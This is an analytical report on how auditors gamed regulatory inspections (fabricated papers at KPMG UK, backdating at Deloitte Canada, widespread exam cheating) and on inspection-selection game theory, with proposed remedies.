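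An independent tribunal heard the case over five weeks in early 2022. *The FRC Disciplinary Tribunal's Decision in KPMG* (Highley, Bubb Humfryes and Grantham, 2023) describes how members of the teams altered and created documents during the inspections, then presented them as papers from the original audit that they had forgotten to file. This excuse is hard to disprove because busy teams do sometimes forget to file papers.

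The Regenersis paper concerned goodwill, which is the part of the price paid for a business that exceeds the value of its identifiable assets. A company must write goodwill down if the business turns out to be worth less, and its auditor must test the company's judgement of whether it has. The FRC's *Sanctions against KPMG and others in connection with Regenersis & Carillion audits* (2022) records that two KPMG managers helped create a false or misleading goodwill paper and misled the inspectors about when and how it was made. The goodwill paper also described audit work that the team had not done.

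In the Carillion inspection, the team gave the inspectors minutes of year-end "clearance" meetings. *The Executive Counsel to the FRC v KPMG*, by QEB Hollis Whiteman, the barristers' chambers that represented the FRC's side, describes these as meetings between KPMG's group audit team and the overseas auditors of parts of Carillion. KPMG staff wrote the minutes during the inspection, several months after the audit. The FRC's lawyers also made an allegation about the content of the minutes, which the tribunal found not proved. But even accurate minutes would have misled the inspectors about what records the team had kept during the audit.

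The other Carillion paper was a spreadsheet that Richard Kitchen, a senior manager, created during the inspection. It purported to record how the team had selected construction contracts for testing. An auditor cannot test every contract at a large builder, so an inspector will want to know whether the team picked the risky ones and why. The tribunal found that Kitchen had also used the spreadsheet to claim that the team had done work it had not done.

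| Person | Position | Finding | Sanction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peter Meehan | Partner on the Carillion audit | Dishonest over the minutes; lacked integrity over the contract paper | Excluded for 10 years, fined £250,000 |
| Alistair Wright | Senior manager | Dishonest over the goodwill paper and the minutes | Excluded for 8 years, fined £45,000 |
| Adam Bennett | Manager, later senior manager | Dishonest over the goodwill paper and the minutes; lacked integrity over the contract paper | Excluded for 8 years, fined £40,000 |
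| Richard Kitchen | Senior manager | Dishonest over the minutes and the contract paper | Excluded for 7 years, fined £30,000 |
| Stuart Smith | Director on the Regenersis audit | Settled before the hearing; reckless and lacked integrity | Excluded for 3 years, fined £150,000 |
| Pratik Paw | Assistant manager | Lacked integrity over the minutes; not dishonest | Severe reprimand |

The exclusions are from the Institute of Chartered Accountants in England and Wales, the main professional body. Smith's misconduct was misleading inspectors about Meehan's role in the Regenersis audit, and was separate from the three false papers.

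KPMG accepted liability for what its people had done. The tribunal fined the firm £20 million, reduced to £14.4 million because KPMG had reported the matter itself, cooperated and made admissions. The tribunal also severely reprimanded KPMG and ordered it to hire an independent reviewer to examine how it deals with inspections. The firm agreed to pay £3.95 million towards the cost of the investigation. The case included no allegation of misconduct in the audits themselves, or that either company's accounts were wrong.

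The inspectors had not caught any of this. The FRC opened its investigation in November 2018 after KPMG reported the Carillion matter, and added Regenersis in July 2019 after a second report from the firm. By then, the false goodwill paper had gone undetected for about four years. The tribunal concluded that the misconduct was discovered only because KPMG reported it, which suggests that the 28 percent discount on the firm's fine was worthwhile for the regulator.

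Paw's treatment was more contentious. He was the most junior of the six and had volunteered to help with the Carillion inspection, and Wright then told him to copy the meeting notes, according to City A.M.'s *Junior KPMG auditor ‘should have questioned’ manager’s instructions, tribunal says*. The FRC's lawyers sought a £50,000 fine and a four-year exclusion. The tribunal thought Paw should have questioned the instruction and, if necessary, gone to his performance manager or the firm's ethics partner, but it imposed only the reprimand.

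Osborne Clarke, a law firm that acted for one of the accused, suggests in *FRC obtains significant sanctions against audit team members* (2022) that the case might make juniors more willing to challenge their seniors, or just less willing to take on difficult work. A third possibility is that juniors who have typed up a false paper keep quiet about it. They are among the few people who can report it, and are less likely to do so if admitting their part could end their careers.

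### Changing the computer's clock

Inspectors use sign-off dates to check whether a senior auditor reviewed the work before the firm issued its report. Until November 2016, auditors at Deloitte's Canadian firm could choose these dates themselves in the firm's audit software. Deloitte's global network then changed the software to take the date from the clock on the auditor's own computer. The change was part of a drive against backdating, which came after the PCAOB found altered files outside Canada.

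Auditors could change that clock, and some staff in the firm's national office knew it. According to CPA Ontario, which regulates accountants in the province, these staff looked for a way to prevent or detect such changes and concluded that there was none. They considered telling auditors not to change the clock, but decided that a warning might spread the idea.

CPA Ontario's settlement with an audit firm describes 930 instances of backdating audit papers, on at least 39 audits between November 2016 and May 2018. At least 35 people did it, from students to partners, including some of the partners responsible for quality review. More than half of the backdating took place after the firm had issued its audit report, and gave the papers dates from before the report.

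The alterations often began with a quality check. The Canadian Public Accountability Board (CPAB) is Canada's counterpart to the PCAOB. Its *Order* (2021) explains that Deloitte teams ran a program the firm had built to find missing sign-offs and inconsistent dates, such as a preparer who had signed after the reviewer. Team members then told colleagues, including partners, to add the missing signatures and backdate them.

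The backdating occurred while teams were assembling their files or earlier, and the Canadian regulators did not tie it to notice of any particular inspection. It counts as inspection gaming because it made the files look more orderly to anyone who later inspected them, without improving the audits. But many of those involved may not have had an inspector in mind. They told Deloitte's investigators that they were trying to record when they had done the work and wanted to avoid writing a note. CPA Ontario's investigators found that in many cases the dates they chose were not the dates the work was done.

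Nobody knows how much backdating there was. The computers' event logs went back six months at most, and showed how long a clock had been wrong but not what the auditor had done in that time. Most of the known cases came from a review of about 83,000 emails, which could not identify anyone who changed a clock without mentioning it in an email. Deloitte nevertheless concluded that the backdating had not compromised its audits. CPA Ontario criticised this conclusion as not sceptical enough, noting that Deloitte's reviewers had not rated the significance of the affected paper in 731 of the 930 instances.

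The PCAOB's case, in September 2021, was narrower, covering at least six audits and two quarterly reviews under PCAOB standards, as Compliance Week reported. The PCAOB mainly faulted Deloitte Canada's quality control, because staff had known of the risk and the firm had not done enough about it. It fined the firm $350,000, as Going Concern reported in *Deloitte Canada Fined $350,000 By the PCAOB For Fudging Audit Workpapers*. Deloitte neither admitted nor denied the PCAOB's findings, but in its later settlement with CPA Ontario it admitted breaches and paid a fine of C$900,000 and C$695,000 in costs.

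An audit partner raised concerns about backdating in February 2018, and by early March Deloitte had removed staff's ability to change the date on their computers, although at least one partner kept backdating until May. Taking the time from a central server from the start would have been better. Even a reliable timestamp only records when somebody signed a paper, so it cannot show that they read it.

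### How common the practice is

In April 2016 the PCAOB's staff published an alert about altering audit files. The PCAOB had already punished firms and individuals for this over several years, and according to Accounting Today's *PCAOB Warns Auditors against Improperly Altering Documents*, the staff had recently seen evidence that the practice was continuing. The PCAOB's *Enforcement Spotlight* adds that the new cases came from "a range of firms", including members of global networks.

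Neither the alert nor the follow-up estimates how often firms alter files. By about early 2017, the PCAOB had issued 33 disciplinary orders over failures to cooperate with inspections and 28 over failures to cooperate with investigations. Most of these involved altered documents. The orders revoked the registration of 18 firms and barred 45 people.

That is a small number for a regulator that inspects a couple of hundred firms a year. Either alteration is rare or inspectors rarely notice it. The KPMG UK case suggests that inspectors rarely notice, since they accepted false papers in both inspections, but two inspections are too few to be sure.

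In the alert, the PCAOB also warned auditors that the penalty for altering a file may be far worse than the consequences of the deficiency they want to hide (Tysiac, 2016, *PCAOB warns against altering audit documentation*). This was true of Maughan, who lost his career as an auditor of listed companies. But a severe penalty deters people only if they expect to be caught, and the auditors in the KPMG UK case had some reason to think they would not be.

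### A shorter editing period

The PCAOB has responded mainly by giving auditors less time to edit their files. In May 2024 it voted to cut the maximum time between issuing the audit report and locking the file from 45 days to 14. It argued that the change would reduce the opportunity for improper alteration and let inspections start sooner. It also expected better records, because people find it hard to describe a test accurately long after they did it. The old limit dated from when teams assembled files on paper, and electronic files had made that much time unnecessary.

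Some commenters on the proposal thought 14 days was too short, citing increasingly complex audits, staff shortages, the risk of a computer failure and older technology at small firms. One also doubted that the change would much affect the timing of inspections. The PCAOB replied convincingly to the point about complexity that the auditor has to resolve difficult questions before issuing the report, so they should not slow down the filing afterwards.

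Two investor groups wanted firms to lock their audit files within two days. The PCAOB acknowledged that some firms already lock their files quickly, but thought a two-day limit would leave no room for unexpected problems and cause accidental breaches. Two other commenters said a 14-day limit would not require significant changes at most firms. Firms can still set themselves a tighter limit than the rules require.

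The PCAOB phased in the new limit. It applies to audits of financial years beginning on or after 15 December 2024 for firms that issued audit reports on more than 100 issuers in 2024, and on or after 15 December 2025 for all other firms. For clients that report by calendar year, the large firms therefore first had to meet it in early 2026, and smaller firms will have to do so in early 2027. The PCAOB's documentation standard, *AS 1215*, changes again on 15 December 2026, but those amendments belong to a separate package on quality control (Federal Register, 2025).

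The shorter period would probably have helped most against KPMG's use of its leaked list in 2016. The largest US listed companies with a December year-end had to file their accounts by the end of February, so a 14-day limit would have locked their audit files by mid-March, before the list reached KPMG on 28 March. Some smaller clients could file later, and a few of their audit files might still have been open under a 14-day limit, but probably not under a two-day one.

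A shorter deadline for completing the audit file would have done little in the other cases. Khan swapped his memo after the file was locked, and Maughan changed papers months or years after the deadline. Hay & Watson had already ignored a limit of 45 days. At KPMG in the UK, the team handed the false papers straight to the inspectors, so they did not have to go into the file. A shorter deadline also cannot stop an auditor from falsely recording, during the audit, that a test was done.

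Auditors at Deloitte Canada backdated signatures by changing their computer clocks. They did so while assembling their files or earlier, before the files were locked, so a tighter deadline for locking them would not have made backdating any harder.

A deadline for archiving audit files works only if the files can't be changed afterwards. Khan's swap would have been easy to spot if PwC had sent the regulator a digital fingerprint of the complete file, including scans of the paper binder, on the day it archived the audit. A fingerprint is a short code computed from the file's contents, and it changes if anyone alters them. The same technique could reveal tampering with an AI evaluator's records.

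A fingerprint would not have exposed the Carillion minutes, because the team openly said that they were missing from the file. When a team offers such a paper, the inspector can ask for the original electronic document and the emails in which it was first sent around. The tribunal in the KPMG case relied heavily on emails from the time, and a team that really did take minutes at a meeting with overseas colleagues would probably have sent them to somebody. If the team cannot produce any trace of the paper from before the inspection, the inspector can treat it as new and judge the audit on the file as the firm locked it.

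## Cheating on ethics and training exams

An audit file shows what a team did, but not whether its members knew enough to do it well, so regulators rely heavily on licences and training records. In most US states, accountants must pass an ethics exam to become certified public accountants (CPAs), and then keep taking courses, typically 120 hours every three years, to stay licensed. Audit firms run many of these courses themselves, online, with a test at the end, and add compulsory courses of their own.

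A passed exam serves as evidence of competence that nobody observes directly. PCAOB standards require a firm to have reasonable assurance that it assigns work to people with the technical training to do it. A partner staffing a bank audit can't examine every junior on loan losses, but can check who has passed the loan-loss course. An inspector reviewing the firm's quality control system can check the same records. The Dutch Authority for the Financial Markets (AFM), which supervises audit firms in the Netherlands, treats up-to-date professional competence as part of that system in *PCAOB imposes administrative fine of $ 25 mln on KPMG Accountants Nederland* (2024).

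Even an honest pass is fairly weak evidence of skill at auditing, since someone can do well on a multiple-choice test about leases and still audit leases badly. A pass is hardly evidence at all if colleagues share the answers.

### Whether exam cheating is inspection gaming

Most of the people who cheated probably just wanted to get through a compulsory course and weren't thinking about an inspector. But as with the backdating at Deloitte Canada, exam cheating still counts as inspection gaming when an inspector relies on the training records.

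Cheating on exams is still a different kind of failure from altering an audit file. It does not change the deficiency rate, because inspectors judge each audit on its working papers. It also deceives the firm, which no longer knows which of its staff are competent, whereas an audit team that backdates an audit test knows it never did the work.

Some cases were directly linked to a regulator or a compliance target. Staff at KPMG's US firm shared answers on training that the SEC had ordered. The PCAOB (2024) found that the partner responsible for compliance with online training at Deloitte's Philippine firm gave other audit partners the answers at least six times. In a related case, the PCAOB (2025) fined PwC Singapore $1.5 million over its tests of whether staff followed the rules on independence from clients, and criticised the ethical culture of the office responsible for independence.

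### The main cases

According to the SEC's 2019 order on KPMG, the firm's US auditors who had passed a test would email images of their answers to colleagues or print them out. Most of those involved were junior, but partners in charge of audits also swapped answers with one another and with their subordinates.

Some KPMG auditors cheated by lowering the pass mark on their own tests. Until November 2015, the web link that KPMG sent to each test-taker included the text "MasteryScore=70", which set the pass mark at 70 percent, and anyone could lower it by editing the number. Twenty-eight auditors did this at least four times, and some people passed with less than 25 percent of the questions right.

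The SEC-ordered training followed a failed audit of an oil and gas company. In an August 2017 settlement, KPMG agreed to have its auditors take at least 12 hours of courses on the areas where the SEC had found fault. After the cheating was discovered, KPMG made everyone covered by that settlement retake the tests. The SEC's order does not give the new scores, which would have been some of the best available evidence of how much the cheating had hidden.

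According to the SEC's *In the Matter of Ernst & Young LLP* (2022), more than 200 auditors at EY's US firm also used a software flaw between 2012 and 2015 that let them pass tests with as little as one correct answer. A whistleblower reported the flaw in December 2014, and EY disciplined those involved and added warnings to its tests. By 2016, staff in its Denver office were sharing answer keys instead. Between 2017 and 2021, 49 EY auditors sent or received keys to CPA ethics exams. Hundreds more cheated on other courses, including one meant to ensure they could judge whether a client's accounts were fair.

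More than 500 people at KPMG Netherlands took part in cheating on tests between October 2017 and December 2022, according to Ho (2024), in *US Audit Regulator Imposes Record Penalty on KPMG Netherlands*. They emailed each other questions and answers or sat tests together. According to the PCAOB's *In the Matter of Marc Hogeboom* (2024), the head of the firm's audit practice got several subordinates to sit with him and help while he took online tests in 2020. The chairman of the supervisory board, which is supposed to hold management to account, had a staff member beside him for two tests in 2021. He left for a meeting during one test, and the staff member finished it for him.

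The PCAOB (2025) found that hundreds of people at each of the other Big Four firms in the Netherlands had also shared answers. BusinessWorld reported that nearly all the audit partners at Deloitte Philippines took part in answer sharing. The PCAOB had also fined KPMG Australia (Ho, 2021, *U.S. Audit Regulator Disciplines KPMG Australia for Cheating by its Auditors*).

| Firm | Period of cheating | Known scale | Penalty on the firm |
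|---|---|---|---|
| KPMG US | Until at least 2018 | Extensive, at all ranks | $50 million in 2019, including for the leaked lists |
| EY US | 2012 to 2021 | Over 200 used the software flaw; hundreds shared answers | $100 million in 2022 |
| KPMG Australia | 2016 to 2020 | Widespread | $450,000 in 2021 |
| KPMG Netherlands | 2017 to 2022 | More than 500 people | $25 million in 2024 |
| Deloitte Philippines | 2017 to 2019 | Nearly all audit partners | $1 million in 2024 |
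| Deloitte Indonesia | 2021 to 2023 | More than 200 people | $1 million in 2024 |
| Deloitte Netherlands | 2018 to 2022 | Hundreds | $3 million in 2025 |
| PwC Netherlands | 2018 to 2022 | Hundreds | $3 million in 2025 |
| EY Netherlands | 2018 to 2022 | Hundreds | $2.5 million in 2025 |

By April 2024, the PCAOB had punished nine firms for answer sharing since 2021. In February 2025 it fined PwC's Israeli affiliate $2.75 million (Ho, 2025, *US Regulator Fines Dutch Affiliates of Deloitte, EY, PwC $8.5M*). The SEC's orders on KPMG and EY do not link any particular faulty audit to a cheated exam, so it's hard to say how much the cheating harmed investors.

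### Why so many people cheated

A colleague's answers are only useful if the questions stay the same. Answer keys circulated for years, which suggests that these firms reused their questions heavily. Staff also took the tests online with nobody watching, so all they needed to cheat was an email or a colleague sitting beside them.

The consequences of failing gave people a reason to cheat. KPMG's US auditors had three attempts at each test. After two failures, the firm told their performance manager. After three, they had to repeat the course and stop doing audit work until they passed, and they understood that their pay could suffer. A firm has good reason to keep people who fail off its audits, but the rule gives those who don't know the material the strongest reason to cheat.

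EY's staff mainly explained the cheating by saying that they were too busy with work or that they could not pass after several attempts. A busy expert who copies the answers may be competent, while someone who has failed repeatedly may not be, but their training records look the same.

Bosses who cheated made it harder for juniors to refuse or complain. The people who helped Hogeboom worked on his audits. But it seems cheating can spread without senior leaders taking part. The PCAOB found that senior leaders were involved at Deloitte and PwC in the Netherlands, but it made no such finding about EY Netherlands, where hundreds of people cheated, including some partners.

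### Why the cover-up cost more

In June 2019, two days after announcing KPMG's penalty, the SEC asked EY whether it had received any complaints about cheating. That same day, an EY employee told a manager that a colleague had emailed them the answers to a CPA ethics exam. EY replied to the SEC the next day, listing five earlier matters and giving the impression that it had no current problem.

EY's senior lawyers knew about the new tip by 21 June. The firm began a large investigation and by the autumn had confirmed cheating in several offices, but it never corrected its reply to the SEC. It decided to tell the PCAOB only once it had "a credible plan in place to address the problem", which took another four months. The SEC learned of the cheating from the PCAOB in March 2020, almost nine months after asking.

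The resulting $100 million penalty was the largest the SEC had ever imposed on an audit firm. In the SEC's *Ernst & Young to Pay $100 Million Penalty* (2022), its enforcement director said that hindering the investigation was as shocking as the cheating. KPMG had paid half as much for cheating and the leaked lists together. Some KPMG partners had also tried to hide evidence. One deleted text messages containing answers and encouraged a junior partner to say that the texts had been lost by accident. But KPMG itself had reported the cheating to the SEC.

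KPMG Netherlands told the PCAOB and the AFM in March 2022 that it had seen no indications of answer sharing and so had not investigated. The firm sent this reply for approval to its management and supervisory boards, each of which had a member who had cheated. After a whistleblower came forward in July 2022, the firm told the PCAOB that it had known nothing before then. In or around December, Hogeboom told the chief executive about one occasion when he had received answers, but gave the wrong dates. The chief executive told nobody for about six months. PCAOB chair Williams said in *Chair Williams Press Conference Remarks* that the firm corrected its statements only after a second whistleblower came forward.

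The PCAOB (2024) fined KPMG Netherlands $25 million, its largest fine ever. It also permanently barred Hogeboom and fined him $150,000. The other three Dutch firms paid $2.5 million to $3 million each for cheating on a broadly similar scale over almost the same years. The PCAOB said it would have fined them significantly more without their "extraordinary cooperation".

Such a large gap makes sense. A regulator can't search every inbox at every firm, so it often has to start by asking. If lying cost no more than confessing, a firm would have little reason to confess. Suppose a firm expects a fine of $3 million if it confesses and $25 million if the regulator catches it lying. If it cares only about fines, it should confess whenever it thinks the chance of being caught is above 12 percent. If the fine for lying were $6 million, the chance would have to be above 50 percent.

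SEC commissioner Hester Peirce dissented from the EY settlement. According to Cleary Gottlieb's *SEC Imposes Largest-Ever Audit-Firm Penalty in Exam-Cheating Case* (2022), she thought it unclear where a duty to keep correcting a voluntary reply came from or how far it went. She also found the size of the penalty "puzzling" compared with KPMG's. Her legal point seems fair, and a new regulator could avoid the problem by writing the duty to correct into its rules.

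Cooperation may not fully explain the smaller Dutch fines either. In June 2025, Republican lawmakers were trying to abolish the PCAOB. Robert Pawlewicz, an accounting professor, told CFO Dive that the PCAOB might have accepted smaller fines to finish the cases in time. He also expected fewer such cases under a new board, because critics see exam cheating as too far removed from audits. If he is right, a fall in cases would not mean that staff had stopped cheating.

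### AI tools and the end of remote exams

To share answers, someone first has to take the test. With a chatbot, that is no longer necessary.

In July 2025, a KPMG Australia partner taking a compulsory course on the use of AI uploaded the training materials to an AI tool to help answer a test question. The partner was a registered company auditor, according to Accounting Times' *KPMG partner uses AI to cheat on AI test, faces fine* (2026), and the firm's own detection tools flagged the case in August. KPMG made the partner retake the test and fined them about A$10,000, which HCAMag's *KPMG partner fined over AI exam breach* says will come out of future income.

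International Accounting Bulletin's *KPMG Australia penalises partner* reported that the firm had found 28 cases of staff using AI in internal exams since that July. This is evidence that monitoring can catch some people, but it doesn't tell us how many it misses. KPMG has promised to publish its AI cheating cases with its annual results. That is welcome, but a firm that looks harder for cheating will report more cases, and other firms can choose not to publish theirs. The Irish Times' *KPMG partner in Australia fined over using AI to pass AI test* (2026) quotes the Australian corporate regulator as saying that audit firms do not have to report such misconduct, because individual partners are supposed to report themselves to their professional bodies.

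Professional bodies have the same problem with their qualifying exams. The Association of Chartered Certified Accountants (ACCA), the world's largest accounting body, has more than 500,000 students. From March 2026 it moved its scheduled exams back to exam centres, except in countries that have none (ACCA, *FAQs on the limited availability of remote exams*). Its chief executive said that cheating systems were outpacing the safeguards, according to The Decoder's *AI fraud forces world's largest accounting body to end online exams*. One student described a friend photographing the questions and giving them to a chatbot.

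Invigilators watched candidates online during ACCA's remote exams. Kingsley Napley's *Accountancy regulators confront AI cheating in exams* (2026) traces the remote format to the Covid-19 pandemic and notes that ACCA now finds such supervision too difficult. Exam halls may not fully solve the problem, though. Park's *Aspiring accountants face tougher odds as AI reshapes hiring* (November 2026) reported that a cheating scandal had raised new doubts about the fairness of South Korea's CPA exam.

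### What might work

Firms have mostly tried warnings, with discouraging results. After the SEC punished KPMG in 2019, EY's US chair told all staff that sharing answers was highly unethical, but 91 auditors later requested, used or shared answer keys. Deloitte Indonesia's staff cheated despite numerous warnings from global and regional leadership. More people might have cheated without the warnings. Some EY staff who did not report their colleagues said they had not realised that sharing answers was cheating, although a 2017 message to staff had used the word in capital letters.

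Fixing the software prevents one way of cheating but not others. KPMG's auditors could no longer edit the pass mark after November 2015, but they kept sharing answers.

**Fresh question pools** would make answer keys less useful. If each test drew 20 questions at random from a pool of 200, one colleague's answers would cover only two of the next person's questions on average. But the combined answers of ten colleagues would cover about 13, one short of a 70 percent pass mark, so the firm would have to keep replacing questions. The enforcement cases include no test of this approach, and it would not stop people from using chatbots or sitting the test together.

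**Supervision** deals with both, if the invigilator is in the room and keeps phones out. The evidence for supervision is ACCA's decision, which reflects long experience of running exams, but ACCA has published no figures on how much cheating it expects to prevent. Supervising every short training test at a large firm would be expensive. A cheaper option is to randomly select some of the people who passed and give them a similar test in a supervised room. If 95 percent passed online but only 60 percent pass in the room, the firm and its inspector learn that the online results are unreliable, though some of the drop may be due to forgetting.

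**Practical tests** would better measure the skills auditors need. An examiner could give an auditor a short file with planted errors, ask which conclusions the evidence does not support, and then question the auditor about the answer. A shared answer key would help little in that conversation. Such tests take more of examiners' time, and marking them requires more judgement. A written version done at home would be no harder to cheat on than a multiple-choice exam, since current AI models could probably do much of it. None of these cases shows how well practical tests work for auditors, but an inspector who is already interviewing an audit team could try a few such questions with little extra effort.

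**Answer-similarity checks** flag people who make the same mistakes. If two people independently get the same five questions wrong, and each question has three equally tempting wrong options, all five of their answers will match only about once in 243 cases. Some wrong options are usually more tempting than others, which makes innocent matches more likely, so a match is a reason to investigate, not proof of cheating. The check can't detect sharing if all the shared answers are correct.

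Completion times could catch some of those cases, because someone copying from an answer key may finish a long test in a couple of minutes. KPMG Netherlands' training platforms recorded when each person opened and completed a test, but the firm monitored only whether people had finished.

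## Predictable selection and advance notice

An audit firm that can guess which audits an inspector will choose can game the inspection without stealing the list of selected audits or falsifying documents. It can put its best people on the audits it expects to be chosen and cut corners on the rest. If it then learns the selection a few weeks before the inspectors arrive, it can also rehearse its answers.

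### Forecasting the regulator's choices

KPMG hired its forecasting consultant shortly before Brian Sweet brought it the PCAOB's files, and according to the SEC's order, the forecast then incorporated the stolen material. Sweet passed on the selection criteria. He also spoke to the consultant in September 2015 and explained, among other things, how inspectors used confidential information from other parts of the PCAOB and from the SEC. The order does not give the forecasts' accuracy, but KPMG's leaders probably did not think they were good enough, because they eagerly used thirteen leaked names in March 2016.

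Later research suggests that a firm can predict much of the PCAOB's selection from public facts alone. In *Deciphering the PCAOB Inspection Process*, Daniel Aobdia, Min Shen and two colleagues used the SEC's records of which computers opened which company filings on its website. They identified the PCAOB's computers, and so could see whose filings its staff read between 2007 and 2016.

PCAOB staff also read filings for reasons other than inspections. George Mason University's *Peeking behind the PCAOB's curtain* (2025) describes two checks that the reading was connected with inspections. The first looked at small audit firms, which the PCAOB inspects about every three years, and found that searches rose by 61 to 132 percent in inspection years. The second used the names of 40 KPMG clients on the PCAOB's leaked lists, which the researchers found in the transcripts of David Middendorf's trial.

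They then built a model to predict inspections of Big Four audits from public data, and its predictions closely matched the actual inspections. The PCAOB inspects audits of the largest companies almost every year. Other triggers for inspection include a change of auditor, the departure of a chief financial officer, a bankruptcy, a restatement (a correction of accounts already published) and a letter from the SEC questioning a company's filings. The departure of a chief executive did not seem to matter.

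An audit firm knows all of this about its own clients, sometimes before the public does, and also knows which of its audits the PCAOB picked in earlier years, so it could probably predict the PCAOB's selections better than the researchers could. Shen said the main obstacle to a perfect model was the unknown number of audits that the PCAOB picks at random.

The researchers also doubt that the PCAOB gains much from being so predictable, because most of the events that trigger its inspections already suggest a poor audit. The audits that their model rated likely to be inspected were no more likely to be followed by a restatement. That might mean that the PCAOB was choosing the wrong audits to inspect, or that the auditors expected an inspection and took more care.

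### Whether effort follows the inspector

The best evidence that auditors shift their effort comes from large firms' internal inspections, in which a firm's own reviewers check a sample of its partners' audits. Aobdia and Petacchi's *The Effect of Audit Firm Internal Inspections on Auditor Effort* found that teams could often predict these inspections and concentrated their effort on the audits that reviewers later selected. The extra effort made a good rating more likely. Teams returned to their old level of effort after a good rating, but after a bad one they worked harder on that client in later years.

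Riskier audits need more work and are more likely to be reviewed, which could explain some of this pattern even if auditors were not guessing which audits would be reviewed. This difference in risk does not easily explain why effort fell again after a good rating.

Aobdia and Petacchi found some evidence that the clients' accounts were more reliable in the year of the inspection, so the extra work wasn't all for show. When a team worked harder after a bad rating, the accounts improved only if the PCAOB had not found the firm's inspection programme deficient. An earlier version of the paper, *Do Audit Firms' Internal Inspection Programs Have Teeth?*, suggests that under a weak programme the additional hours probably went into excessive documentation. A predictable inspection can therefore produce a better audit, but only of the clients that the team expects the reviewers to pick, and only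 if the reviewers can tell a better audit from one that just has more documentation.

There is less evidence on whether auditors move effort between topics. KPMG's programme on banks' loan losses is one example, since the firm chose a topic that inspectors had repeatedly criticised. *PCAOB Monitoring and Auditor Effort* (Liu and Matsuno, 2026) cites earlier work by Aobdia in which firms' responses to inspections often followed the standards behind the PCAOB's published findings. A regulator wants firms to fix known weaknesses, so this is a problem only if they take the time from other important work. An inspector who reviews only the usual topics will not find out whether they have done so.

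### When a shortcut pays

Suppose a firm cares only about money and is considering a shortcut on one audit. Let p be the chance that the inspector picks that audit, F the penalty if the inspector finds the shortcut, and c the saving from the shortcut. The threat of inspection deters the firm when p × F exceeds c.

Now suppose that the firm has 100 engagements (separate audits) and the inspector has time for ten. The inspector considers 30 of them risky, for reasons the firm can also see. A shortcut on any engagement saves $50,000, and the penalty is $1 million. The firm will take the shortcut unless the chance of inspection is above 0.05.

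| How the inspector picks ten audits | Chance of inspection | Audits on which a shortcut pays |
|---|---|---|
| At random from all 100 | 0.10 for each | None |
| From the 30 risky audits only | 0.33 for each risky audit, 0 for the others | 70 |
| Six from the risky audits and four from the others, at random within each group | 0.20 for each risky audit, 0.057 for the others | None |
| By any method, but the list leaks before the work is done | 1 for ten audits, 0 for the rest | 90 |

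Purely risk-based selection wastes deterrence. The expected penalty on each risky audit is about $333,000, far more than the inspector needs, while the firm can safely save $3.5 million on the other 70, or $50,000 each. Moving four inspections to those 70 would raise the expected penalty on each to about $57,000, which is more than the firm saves. Four is the minimum, because three would raise it to only $43,000.

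In this example, a purely random draw works as well as the mixture, but it can fail if firms save more by taking shortcuts on risky audits. A complicated bank's audit has more work to skip. If skipping it saves $150,000, the chance of inspection has to be above 0.15 to deter the firm. A random draw from all 100 audits gives only a 0.10 chance, but six inspections among the 30 risky audits give each of those a 0.20 chance. Mistakes in risky audits may also do more harm, which is another reason to inspect them more often.

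The calculation assumes that inspectors always find the shortcut when they open a file. If they miss half of the shortcuts in the files they open, the chance that the firm is caught taking a shortcut on one of the 70 ordinary audits falls to 0.029, and taking it becomes worthwhile again. A team that misleads inspectors with a backdated paper or a well-rehearsed answer lowers the chance of detection, and choosing a better sample of audits will not make up for that.

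The size of F is uncertain because it consists mostly of lost reputation and clients, not fines. Liu and Matsuno add a later penalty, the heavier monitoring that an audit firm can expect after a bad result. They propose to measure how much of auditors' effort goes into avoiding deficiencies now and how much into avoiding future scrutiny, but they have not yet reported results.

The chance of inspection can also be very low, with George Mason University putting it at as little as 2 percent for audits by the firms that the PCAOB inspects every year. At that rate, the penalty needed to deter a shortcut would have to be more than 50 times the saving, or over $2.5 million for a shortcut that saves $50,000. But a higher penalty would give a firm that has already taken the shortcut more reason to hide it. *Optimal Fines under Announced and Surprise Inspections* notes that economists have given such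 avoidance much attention because it makes enforcement less effective.

### Inspection games

Game theorists call this an inspection game. One player decides whether to comply, the other decides where to look, and each wants to anticipate the other. In the simplest version, a firm has two audits and the inspector has time for one. If the inspector always picks the larger audit, the firm cuts corners on the smaller, and it switches when the inspector does. The firm can exploit any fixed rule once it knows the rule.

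The inspector's best strategy is therefore to choose audits at random. The firm may know that each audit has a 50 percent chance of inspection, but it doesn't know which one to neglect. The chances do not have to be equal. A sensible inspector would first give every audit a high enough chance of inspection to make shortcuts unprofitable, then use the remaining inspections where a bad audit would do the most damage. In the example with 100 audits, a little over five inspections are enough to deter shortcuts on every audit, which leaves almost five for the audits that worry the inspector most.

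Such a plan is hard to stick to, because random inspections will find very little if they deter shortcuts. An inspector under pressure to show results will be tempted to move inspections back to the risky audits, where there is more to find, and the firm will eventually notice. In the standard solution of the game, where neither player can make a binding promise, the firm cheats just often enough to make inspecting worthwhile. An inspector can do better by publicly committing in advance to a minimum share of random inspections.

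Random selection also makes a leak more valuable. If the firm in the example knows the inspector will look only at risky audits, it already takes 70 shortcuts. The full list would let it take another 20, worth $1 million. Under the mixed method it takes none, so a list that made 90 shortcuts safe would be worth $4.5 million.

The inspector can protect the random part of the sample by drawing it late. In February 2017, KPMG received the leaked names of 47 audits while the teams were still working on them. If the PCAOB had drawn some of the names after the firm locked its files, nobody could have leaked those names in time to affect the work or the working papers. A late draw makes it harder to schedule inspectors with the right expertise, so the PCAOB would have to keep some of their time free before knowing which audits they would inspect.

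A regulator that selects some audits by risk and others at random should publish the two sets of results separately. Suppose that 30 percent of a firm's audits are risky, and that 40 percent of the risky audits and 10 percent of the others are deficient. The firm's true deficiency rate is 19 percent. Inspecting ten risky audits would give an expected rate of 40 percent, while inspecting six risky and four ordinary ones would give 28 percent, although no audit had improved. The CLS Blue Sky Blog suggests that Congress ask whether the PCAOB changed its selection process between the 2024 and 2025 inspections, when the Big Four's rate fell sharply. Separate rates for risk-based and random picks would let outsiders see how much of a drop came from a change in the mix. A handful of random picks per firm is too few to show much about one firm in one year, but the results would become more useful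 over several years.

### When it is better to announce

If there are too few inspections, spreading them evenly may deter nobody. With four inspections for the 100 audits, each audit has a 4% chance of inspection, so the expected penalty for a shortcut is $40,000. This is less than the $50,000 the shortcut saves, so the firm takes all 100 shortcuts.

Suppose instead that the inspector announces, before the work begins, that all four inspections will come from a specified group of 80 audits. Each audit in the group then has a 0.05 chance of being inspected, which equals the threshold. With a group of 79, the chance is just above the threshold, so the firm does those 79 audits properly and cuts corners on the other 21. The inspector has to announce the group because a firm that does not know which audits are in it will treat every audit as having a 0.04 chance. The inspector must still keep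 the four final choices secret.

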